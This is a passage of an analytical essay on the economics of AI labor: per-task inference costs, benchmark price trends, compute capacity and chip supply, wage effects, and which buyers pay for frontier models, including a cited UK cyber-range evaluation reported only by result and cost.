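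The rest of the increase comes from the models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* later put that model's cost at $10.85 per task. If that figure and the one for Fable 5.2 come from the same version of the index, the newer model costs 2.4 times as much per task, even though its input and output tokens are 20% cheaper. Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million output tokens during the tests, compared with 110 million for Fable 5.1. One release earlier, Anthropic had cut the price of cached input for Fable 5.1, which saved about $1.40 per task, but the model wrote 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5 and cost 20% more.

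These are the costs of getting the highest possible score. At its second-highest effort setting, Fable 5.1 scored 65 instead of 66 and cost $2.72 per task instead of $3.76, a saving of 28%.

### The o3 preview and the model that matched it

The best-known case of an expensive new ability comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Most people find them easy. In December 2024, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 at two levels of spending. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher than the more expensive o3 run for about $12 per task, roughly one 390th of the cost. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* attributes this comparison to OpenAI.

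| System | Score | Cost per task | Multiple of human price ($5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% | $26 | 5 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | $4,560 | 912 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, a year later | 90.5% | about $12 | 2.3 |

The human price comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which reports paying people roughly $5 per puzzle. ARC Prize predicted that the system's costs would fall enough to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". A year later, the price of AI had fallen from 912 times the human price to about twice the human price. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the remaining gap would close in another four months.

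However, the 390-fold drop starts from a very wasteful setting. The expensive version of the o3 preview used 172 times as much computing as the cheap version and scored 11.8 percentage points higher. GPT-5.2 Pro cost a little less than half as much as the cheap version and scored about 15 points higher. That is a large improvement, but measured from the cheap version, the price fell only slightly more than twofold.

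The starting price is also an estimate, because OpenAI never sold the version that ARC Prize tested. ARC Prize now prices that version's tokens at the o3-pro rate of $80 per million. It previously used the price of an older model, o1-pro, and one entry in its results still implies about $600 per million. At that rate, the expensive run would have cost around $34,000 per task, and the cost would have fallen almost 3,000-fold over the year.

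### How soon a cheaper model catches up

Since mid-2026, cheaper models have caught up with the best ones within weeks or months. A month after Anthropic released Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of it on the index at a third of the cost. Two weeks after that, Anthropic's Opus 5 overtook Fable 5. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* (The Decoder) reports that Opus 5 at its "high" setting did better than Fable 5 on long office projects and cost $10.41 per task, compared with $22.30 for Fable 5.

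GPT-6 Astra kept its lead over cheaper models for about as long. By the end of September, a model one point behind it cost $0.72 per task, compared with Astra's $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of its cost per task. GPT-6.2 Sol's input and output tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, which alone would reduce the cost per task to 20% of Astra's, so the rest of the saving must come from using fewer tokens or from cheaper cached input.

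Meta's models show that users can also save by accepting a lower score. In Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, Muse Wonder scores 44 at $6.95 per task and Muse Ember scores 36 at $0.14, a fiftieth of the cost. Because Ember scores eight points lower, this difference doesn't show a fall in the price of a fixed level of capability. Muse Spark 1.3 is a fairer comparison, with a score of 37 at $2.39 per task. Meta released Ember about two months after Spark 1.3, and it scores one point lower and costs 94% less.

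The cost of checking determines whether Wonder's extra eight points are worth paying for. If a person spends $20 reviewing each attempt, an attempt costs $26.95 with Wonder and $20.14 with Ember. Wonder is then cheaper per accepted result if it succeeds at least 34% more often than Ember, for example 67% of the time when Ember succeeds 50% of the time. If checking were free, Wonder would have to succeed 50 times as often.

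Open-weight models have also followed the frontier closely, at least on public tests. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. In early September 2026, the open model GLM-5.3 scored about two points below Fable 5 and cost $0.68 per task, roughly a fifth of Fable 5's cost.

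The gap between the best open model and the frontier looks wider on harder tests. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a version of its index in which 60% of the weight comes from tests with private questions or answers, and the gap grew from 3 points to 12. Points on the two versions aren't exactly equivalent, but a fourfold increase suggests that public tests had made the open models look closer to the frontier than they were. The wait for a cheap replacement may therefore be longer than a year for difficult or unfamiliar work.

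### Why new abilities arrive expensive

Developers now get many improvements from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and teaches it to reason at length. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate two effects of this training. One improves the model's answers at a given length, and the other lets it benefit from writing much longer ones.

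Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Claude model that he assumed was its starting point. He fitted a line to Sonnet 3.7's scores at different token counts and estimated what it would score using only as many tokens as the earlier model. He attributed the gain up to that estimated score to better training and the rest to longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
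|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens, so each question cost up to 30 times as much. If most progress comes from longer answers, a new ability will usually be expensive at first.

The evidence is narrow, since it covers one pair of models from one company. Ord also mentions that two Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had attributed only about half of the gain to longer reasoning, based on a comparison of Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched on and off. Ord objects that even with reasoning off, the model wrote answers about twice as long as the earlier model's, so the researchers attributed some of the gain from length to training.

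Epoch AI accepts in its February 2026 reply that newly possible tasks can need a lot of inference, but doubts that they will stay expensive. Ord's data on hourly costs include only models that were at the frontier when released, so they can't be used to measure how quickly a cheaper model took over the same work. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost around three times as much, so the total cost fell only threefold, equivalent to about fivefold per year.

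The reply also gives a hypothetical example in which building the web interface for a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If the price fell tenfold each year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it fell fivefold, the slower end of Epoch AI's range, it would be $10,000 and then $2,000. If a person would do the job for $6,000, AI would reach that price after 11 months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one.

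Epoch AI sees reasons the price decline might slow. Very small models may never become good agents, however well developers train them, and distilled models tend to be brittle. Distilled models also do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which is consistent with the wider gap on private tests.

The next ability can still be expensive at launch. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the maximum number of tokens a model can use productively has grown over time, and that top performance requires both heavy training and heavy inference. A developer who uses a tenth as much training compute needs about 25 times as much inference to reach the same score. Fable 5.2's very long outputs fit this pattern.

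In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays, Ord writes that he expects the growth in inference to run into limits, straining both developers' capacity to serve models and customers' ability to pay. He expects progress to slow appreciably in 2027 or later, so the rapid gains of 2026 don't contradict him. One reader objected that the value of AI work may also rise faster than task length. A firm might gain much more from one finished eight-hour project than from eight one-hour pieces, and so could afford a higher cost per hour.

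### The level a job requires

For most jobs, the standard AI has to meet is fixed. A firm that wants to replace a bookkeeper needs an AI that keeps books as well as the bookkeeper does, and gains little if it can also prove theorems. Once some model can do the job, the firm can wait for a cheaper one. At the rates of decline given above, inference would become a minor cost within a year or two.

In competitive work, the performance a buyer needs rises as the best models improve. A trading firm has to outdo rivals who may have the newest model, and a security team has to stop attackers who may have it too. These buyers keep paying the launch price of each new model. The same can happen in ordinary jobs if employees use AI themselves, because a cheap model working alone then has to match a person assisted by the best model.

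There is little direct evidence of which level buyers choose, but the companies' advice to customers gives some indication. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5, which is half the token price of Fable 5.2, for most everyday coding and knowledge work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* likewise presents Sol as the model for everyday work and Astra as the model for the hardest projects. A seller normally prefers customers to buy the more expensive product, so this advice suggests that most work doesn't need it, although a company short of chips might also steer customers toward smaller models.

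Users' opinions also support this. Kan and colleagues note that many people on social media preferred Google's Gemini 4 Neon to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, although Neon scored 10.1% on their benchmark of difficult professional work and Astra scored 19.3%. They think this is because most of these users don't have problems hard enough to reveal the difference, and because Astra is unpleasant to work with. However, OpenAI and Anthropic offer faster versions of their top models at double the price, which makes sense only if some customers care more about speed than cost.

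When failures are expensive, the best model can be the cheapest choice even when the required standard of work is fixed. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic reports success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for Opus 5.5. Suppose a run costs $26.54 with Fable 5.2, as in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and $5.98 with Opus 5.5, as in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. The second figure comes from an older version of Artificial Analysis' index, so the true cost gap is probably smaller. If a free automatic test could catch every failure and the client could try again, Opus 5.5 would be cheaper, at $28 of inference per accepted project compared with $64 for Fable 5.2.

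Including $20 of human checking and a freelancer to redo the failures, the average project costs $418 with Fable 5.2 and $524 with Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 costs over four times as much to run, but choosing it saves the client $106 per project. If a later model matched Fable 5.2's success rate at Opus 5.5's running cost, the average would fall only from $418 to $397, because most of the money goes to the freelancer.

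## How limited computing capacity affects the price

A firm that replaces one bookkeeper with AI has no effect on the price of computing. If every firm tried this in the same year, they would need more chips than exist, and the price would depend on how much other buyers would pay for them. Today's token prices come from a market in which AI does a small share of office work, so they may not hold if firms try to give AI most of that work.

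### From chips to workers

*Counting AGIs*, a post about AI able to do any intellectual work, estimates the number of AI workers by dividing the available computing by what each worker needs. Measured in tokens, this is

workers = chips × tokens per second per chip × 3,600 / tokens per hour of human work

According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Nvidia had sold 3.4 million Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, which provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated how fast these chips, in racks of 72, could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters.

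To generate each token, a rack fetches about 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes 0.87 milliseconds however many users share the fetch. Suppose *B* users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. In an idealized rack, moving data takes 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds and calculating takes 1.5*B* milliseconds. The two can overlap, so the total time is that of the slower one. The rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users and about 667,000 with 869. Beyond that, adding users slows everyone down without increasing total output. After fitting the model to measured runs, Epoch AI estimated that a full rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second. A provider with half-empty racks can therefore add customers at little cost, but one with full racks needs more chips.

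Longer contexts reduce capacity sharply, because the chips must process more input and read more stored values for each token they write. The table applies the formula to all 3.4 million chips, assuming that an hour of human work takes either 60,000 output tokens, as in the earlier 60-step run, or 600,000. The chips run 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour employee works.

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Tokens per second, all chips | Per chip | Full-time workers, 60,000 tokens an hour | Full-time workers, 600,000 tokens an hour |
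|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 5,900 | 5 billion | 500 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1,800 | 1.5 billion | 150 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 150 | 126 million | 13 million |

The same chips could do the work of 13 million people or 5 billion, depending on how the AI works. Epoch AI puts the average coding agent request at about 25,000 input tokens, which matches the middle row, though long sessions can reach the bottom row. Both rows probably underestimate how much work the chips could do as coding agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as new, although most of a real agent's earlier input is already cached.

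### Epoch AI's estimate of the agent population

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run at once at the end of 2027. They counted each continuously working session of a model as one agent. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, limits how many chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye started from projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027. They converted these shipments into a number of top Nvidia chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

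| Model | Agents at once | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 30 to 170 million | 140 to 720 million |
| Claude Fable 5 alone | 30 to 60 million | 126 to 252 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

In *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, Stewart (2026) gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The upper bound depends on using a cheap model. In AutoDataBench, DeepSeek's model produced usable work 10% of the time, about half the rate of the best agent. Many of the 2 billion agents would therefore produce unusable work.

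The estimate compares hours and leaves out the speed and quality of the work. It also assigns every chip to agents, although developers need many chips for training and research. Slow data center construction could also delay the chips' use. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing capacity serves paying customers, in which case frontier agents would supply the hours of 28 to 144 million full-time workers.

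At current prices, that 20% would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, or very roughly $9 to $90 for each hour an agent runs. At $90 an hour, an agent is cheap only if it does several hours of human work in that hour. But if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster, there will be more agents than buyers want at today's prices. Li and Bye consider such a glut possible, and it would push prices down.

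### How quickly capacity grows

The earlier figures of 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity for running agents and 2.6-fold in raw computing come from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li). The first figure is larger because it uses an index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that counts memory and communication between chips as well as calculating speed. Agents with long contexts depend heavily on memory, so they gain more from new chips than the increase in calculating speed suggests.

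The computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 11, 2026). This growth is still fast, but buyers can't speed it up much in the short run. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* reports that four chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025. A buyer who offers twice the price will mostly take chips from other buyers.

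The leading AI developers have been less constrained than these totals suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that they have grown faster than the world's chip supply because others held most of it. Within a few years, they may hold a much larger share. After that, they could expand only as fast as the industry makes chips, so a shortage could get worse even if production keeps growing at the same rate.

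### The argument from many copies

One reason to expect no shortage is that training a model takes far more computing than running it. From this, Holden Karnofsky concluded in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For example, if training took 10^30 calculations and each copy needs 10^14 a second, the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips.

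The researcher Carl Shulman argues in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* that once AI does the work, doubling the performance of computers roughly doubles the labor supply. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will be enough to run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, replies that the prediction of millions of copies assumes human-level ability comes from training. If developers instead reach it by using 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, which means tens of thousands rather than millions. Alternatively, the chips can run the same number of copies, each a hundredth as fast and perhaps slower than a person. The first human-level systems might also cost more than human labor,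 in which case their work wouldn't bring in enough money to rent more chips.

If each agent needed a hundred times as much inference, Li and Bye's estimate for frontier models would fall to fewer than 2 million agents worldwide. If computing capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year and nothing else improved, it would take three years to restore the original number.

The hundredfold reduction is probably too large, though, because more training also tends to increase the computing needed to run a model. If a developer used 100 times as much computing to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text, running it would take about ten times as much computing per token. The model that relies on inference would then have a tenth as many copies as the larger model, not a hundredth.

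Ord also describes how developers could run many copies again, by distilling a model's long reasoning into a new model that reaches the same answers directly. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way, by repeatedly learning to predict the moves its own slow search had found. The shortage of copies would then last only until somebody trained the cheaper model. On public tests in 2026 this took weeks or months, but it could take longer for harder work.

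### What happens when the chips are full

When buyers want more than the chips can produce, the price rises above serving cost until some of them give up. Suppose the world's chips can do the work of 10 million people at a serving cost of $5 per hour of human work. AI is good enough for three groups of jobs:

| Hourly wage | Jobs AI could do | Jobs AI does with capacity for 10 million | With capacity for 20 million |
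|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 4 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| $80 | 10 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| $30 | 50 million | None | 6 million |
| Price of AI per hour of human work | | About $80 | About $30 |

With capacity for 10 million jobs, the price settles near $80, because at any lower price more employers in the $80 group would want AI than could get it. People paid $30 keep their jobs even though the chips could do the work for $5. Doubling the capacity cuts the price to about $30, but the price doesn't approach $5 until there is enough capacity for all 64 million jobs. In this market, replacement can't go faster than the supply of AI labor grows, even if better technology would allow a much lower price.

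A shortage of computing capacity could raise the price of AI labor to nearly that of a human worker, regardless of what the AI costs to run. A ratio of AI cost to human cost close to 1 would then reflect the scarcity of chips, and a forecaster could learn little from it about how much computing the work needs.

Epoch AI thought in May 2026 that a shortage of computing capacity was near. It estimated that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens that Google and other providers processed had grown about tenfold. Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times, which suggests that demand sometimes exceeded its capacity.

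The comparison of growth rates is weaker evidence. The tenfold figure counts tokens that providers processed, so they must have had enough capacity, partly through smaller models and more efficient serving. Falling prices probably encouraged some of the use. These figures don't measure unmet demand at a fixed price.

Even a real gap of that size might not stop the price of a given ability from falling. If demand at unchanged prices grew tenfold in a year while capacity grew 4.6-fold, and each 1% rise in price reduced demand by about 1%, the price of computing would have to rise about 2.2-fold. But Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score by about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the same work would still get about a third cheaper over the year. Without the shortage, cheaper chips and better algorithms together would cut its price by more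 than three quarters.

Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing capacity to affect buyers unevenly. The largest models would become more expensive and go to the most productive uses, while everyday users would move to smaller models, which are improving fast enough to match today's best soon. Top models' prices rose in the first half of 2026, which fits this prediction, but larger models with higher serving costs would also explain the rise.

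### Whether current prices are subsidized

If AI companies now sell tokens below cost, prices could rise even without a shortage. A rough estimate of serving cost suggests that current prices are well above it. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If each chip takes two kilowatts, including cooling, the data center holds 500,000 chips. If it lasts five years, each chip costs about $1.94 an hour, excluding the cost of borrowing.

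A Blackwell chip running Kimi K2.6 around the clock would produce output for about 9 cents per million tokens with short requests and $3.70 with the longest ones. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, charges $4 per million output tokens and bills input separately. Epoch AI nevertheless guesses that Kimi is sold at close to cost, and that OpenAI's models have a gross margin of about 50%. If the guess about Kimi is right, providers get much less output from their chips than this calculation assumes, perhaps because demand falls at night or they use older chips.

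Anthropic also appears to have a positive margin. Epoch AI reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Stewart puts its annualized revenue at $65 billion. If all $40 billion had gone to serving customers, it would have equaled about 62% of revenue. Some of it went to training and research, so the share spent on serving customers was lower.

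Anthropic's average customer therefore seems unlikely to pay less than the cost of computing, though heavy users on flat subscriptions may. These figures leave out staff and other costs. But any subsidy from investors probably pays mainly for developing future models, and ending it would not by itself force up the price of existing ones.

### How computing and wages adjust to each other

So far, wages have stayed fixed while the price of AI moved. If AI could do a large part of all work, the two would affect each other. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens in an economy where AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing. The amount of any task that gets done is

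work done = human labor + computing used / *α*

where *α* is the computing needed to replace one unit of human work. In the long run, the wage for a skill that competes with AI becomes

wage = *A* × *α*

where *A* is the value of what one more unit of computing could produce. Suppose it takes three chip-hours to replace an hour of an accountant's work, and each chip-hour can produce $20 of output elsewhere. The accountant's hour is then worth $60, because it frees three chip-hours for other uses. An accountant who asked for $70 would lose the work to AI. At $50, employers would rather hire accountants and save the chips, which would push the wage back up.

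In this model, better algorithms don't lower wages if they reduce *α* by the same proportion for every kind of work. When all work takes half as much computing, each chip produces twice as much and is worth twice as much, so the wage stays at $60. The accountant's wage falls if AI improves faster at accounting than at other work.

Restrepo distinguishes two routes to this outcome. When computing is the constraint, firms automate a job some time after AI becomes able to do it, starting with the work that needs the least computing. Wages in each occupation change gradually, which gives people time to move to other tasks. When algorithms are the constraint, firms automate each job as soon as AI can do it. Workers' pay can then drop suddenly, especially when AI learns the last task that required a particular skill.

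Anyone who argues that cost will slow deployment is in effect predicting that the first route will dominate. The low inference costs on tasks that models can already do fit the second route better, since a lack of computing capacity is not what stops firms from automating most of the remaining work. Restrepo thinks the actual path could combine the two.

### Comparative advantage

According to an argument from trade theory, people will keep their jobs as long as computing is scarce, even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an hour on one chip can produce either $500 worth of drug research or an hour of bookkeeping that a person would do for $30. Using the chip for bookkeeping would waste $470, so a person does the bookkeeping. Economists call this comparative advantage, meaning that each producer does the work for which it gives up the least.

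This reasoning holds only as long as the chips have much more valuable uses. As the number of chips grows, firms fill the most valuable uses and turn to less valuable ones. Once another chip-hour of research is worth only $25, it makes sense to use the chip for bookkeeping. The person can still find work, but for at most $25 an hour. Comparative advantage explains why some employment survives, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays well.

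Restrepo also argues that firms would eventually use computing for all essential work, so AI and people would not each specialize completely. If people alone did some essential work, its supply would stay fixed while AI's output kept growing, which would limit the whole economy's growth. Firms might leave people the non-essential work, which Restrepo suggests could include hospitality and live performance, but its pay could not exceed the cost of having AI do it.

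In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could always form a separate economy without it and produce what they used to. Individual workers can still lose, and labor's share of income falls toward zero as computing expands. Total wages could also fall if people and AI compete for other scarce resources, such as land or energy, because a separate human economy would have to outbid data centers for them. He thinks the damage to wages would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

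## Who buys AI labor before it is cheap

If an engineer will do a job for $960, no sensible buyer pays an AI $5,000 for the same result at the same time, however valuable the result is. But the AI may finish sooner, or there may be no engineer to hire. The most a buyer should pay for an accepted AI result is

highest price = human price + (value of the AI's result − value of the person's result)

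where an earlier result is worth more than a later one.

Suppose a fault stops a factory, costing it $10,000 an hour. An engineer at $120 an hour would fix it in eight hours, and an AI would fix it in two. The six hours saved are worth $60,000, so the owner could pay up to $60,960 for the AI, about 64 times the engineer's total of $960. If the AI also took eight hours, the limit would be $960. When nobody is available to do the job, the buyer can pay up to the full value of the AI's result. Parity with the wage is therefore the wrong threshold for buyers who are in a hurry or can't find the people they need.

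### A $168 break-in

There is a published price for work of this kind in computer security. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that evaluates advanced models, describes one of its tests in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks. It imitates a well-defended company and, unlike the institute's earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure.

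| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At $120 an hour, $168 would buy 84 minutes of an engineer's time.

A company could afford to pay much more than the median cost of $168 per run. For example, if it has a 5% chance each year of a break-in that would cost $2 million, and weekly tests would halve that chance, the tests are worth $50,000 a year. At the median cost, 52 runs come to $8,736, and the company would still gain if each run cost up to $961. The tests would probably not replace anybody, because few companies pay people to attack their network every week.

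The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers can't buy this service.

Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that only a few buyers can afford new AI abilities when they first appear. The first model to solve the range did so for less than an engineer earns in four hours. Earlier models seem to have lacked the ability, although a far larger budget might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

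The security firm Irregular found a similar pattern on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any in the top tier. GPT-6 Astra also found zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) that Sol had missed, and its successful runs were substantially cheaper at equal token prices.

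Waiting for a cheaper model saves little money in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in the institute's cyber tests. A 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender who waited half a year for the cheapest model would save about $84 per attempt, which is not worth the delay if attackers already have the better model.

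Mathematical proofs are a more extreme case. If mathematicians have failed for decades to prove a conjecture, no wage would have hired someone who could prove it, so there is no human labor cost from which to calculate a cost ratio. Developers seldom publish how much they spend on computing for such proofs.

### Fields that can justify the best model

The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis built its benchmark, GDPx, around the buyers most likely to pay for frontier models. Kan and colleagues worked with 14 specialist data suppliers to produce 206 tasks in 11 fields. The fields are chip design, hardware design, software engineering, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, law, finance, quantitative trading, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). The benchmark deliberately leaves out industries such as government and real estate.

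Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are uneven. They write, "Many tasks already can’t justify paying for Fable 5.2, much less Fable 7." Their approach makes sense for finding out who will buy the best model, but GDPval's is better for estimating how much human work AI could replace.

High pay makes inference easier to afford, but it doesn't make checking any easier to afford, because the checker is usually an expert too. Rearranging the earlier formula for the cost per accepted result, AI is cheaper than a person when

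success rate > attempt cost / human price + review time / task time

Suppose an AI run costs $100, and a person needs five hours to do the task or one hour to check the AI's work. A lawyer at $400 an hour would charge $2,000 for the task, so the AI saves money only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. For a clerk at $30 an hour, who would charge $150, the threshold is about 87%. Free tokens would lower both thresholds to 20%, the minimum at any wage.

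The best model on GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 19.3%. By this rule, the lawyer would be the better choice even if tokens were free. The score understates the model's usefulness, since the legal and finance tasks give no credit for partly correct work and safety filters block some tasks in other fields. But it suggests that even the buyers with the most money often can't get a model that is able to do the work.

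### Paying for speed and more hands

The software developer Peter Steinberger has disclosed what he spends on running AI agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that running 100 agents continuously for 30 days on a large open-source project costs $300,000 to $1.3 million, depending on how fast they run. That is $4.17 to $18.06 per hour for each agent.

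Other estimates of the hourly cost are similar. The median Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra works out to $10.91 an hour, and Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the cost of using that model as an AI engineer at under $6 an hour. Steinberger's bill is large because 100 agents working around the clock put in as many hours as 420 full-time employees. A developer could hardly hire 420 engineers for one month and then let them go, so the money also buys flexibility that wages don't.

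Some of the spending buys much less. Landymore reports that power users have run up monthly token bills above $150,000, and that many technology workers compete over the size of their bills. Meta bases performance reviews partly on how much employees use AI. Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April. When employees gain status from using tokens and their employer pays, a bill larger than a salary is weak evidence that the work was worth the money.

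Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base salary. An engineer paid $200,000 would get another $100,000 in tokens and, if their output previously matched their pay, would have to produce 50% more to cover the cost. Huang presented this as a way to recruit engineers, so he evidently expects to keep hiring them.

### Computing and payroll at AI laboratories

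AI laboratories are the heaviest early users of AI labor on record. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a later figure for the top researchers. For illustration, the last column uses an assumed cost to OpenAI of $1 million a year per researcher, or $4,000 per working day.

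| OpenAI researcher | Agent use per day | Share of assumed pay |
|---|---|---|
| Median, August 2026 | Over $600 | 15% |
| 90th percentile, August 2026 | Over $7,000 | 175% |
| Top researchers, November 2026 | Up to $23,000 | 575% |

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that OpenAI's median researcher generated over 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) finds that the dollar value of researchers' coding-agent use was still doubling about once a month.

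These sums overstate what OpenAI spends if it has chips to spare. If half the list price is profit, as Epoch AI guesses, the researcher at the 90th percentile uses computing that costs OpenAI about $3,500 a day, slightly less than the assumed pay. If all the chips are in use, the list price is the right measure, because OpenAI could have sold the same tokens to customers.

The agents are still much cheaper per hour than the researchers. In August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The percentiles imply average spending of at least $940 per researcher per day, which is about $38 per agent-hour, compared with $500 an hour for the researcher. The $38 figure is several times the hourly figures from outside the company, perhaps because the count of hours misses some agents working in parallel.

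An AI laboratory as a whole spends far more on computing than on staff. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's grew threefold a year. Epoch AI couldn't separate staff costs from the rest of Anthropic's spending, but a $40 billion payroll would require 40,000 employees costing $1 million each, and Anthropic almost certainly has far fewer.

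This comparison is easy to misread because most of the computing does work that employees could never do. In April 2026, Bryan Catanzaro said that computing costs his team at Nvidia far more than its employees do, according to Landymore's article. That remark is also easy to misread, since he didn't say what the computing was for.

Agents were probably a small part of the Nvidia team's compute cost. At the earlier estimate of $1.94 per chip-hour, an experiment on 100 chips costs $4,656 a day, more than the assumed pay of the researcher running it. If agent use at OpenAI doubled every month until it reached $600 a day in mid-August, it was about $40 a day in mid-April, or 1% of that pay. Nvidia's team may have used agents more than OpenAI's did, but it would have needed to use them about 100 times as much for agents alone to match its payroll. By the fall, agents alone could cost more than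 a researcher's pay, at least among OpenAI's heaviest users.

### Whether AI researchers make inference cheaper

A laboratory can pay a lot for AI research because one improvement applies to everything it runs. Suppose half of Anthropic's $40 billion goes to serving customers. Cutting the cost of inference by 1% would save $200 million a year, so making that cut a month earlier would be worth about $17 million, whatever a researcher earns. A year of agents at $23,000 a day costs $8.4 million, about half as much.

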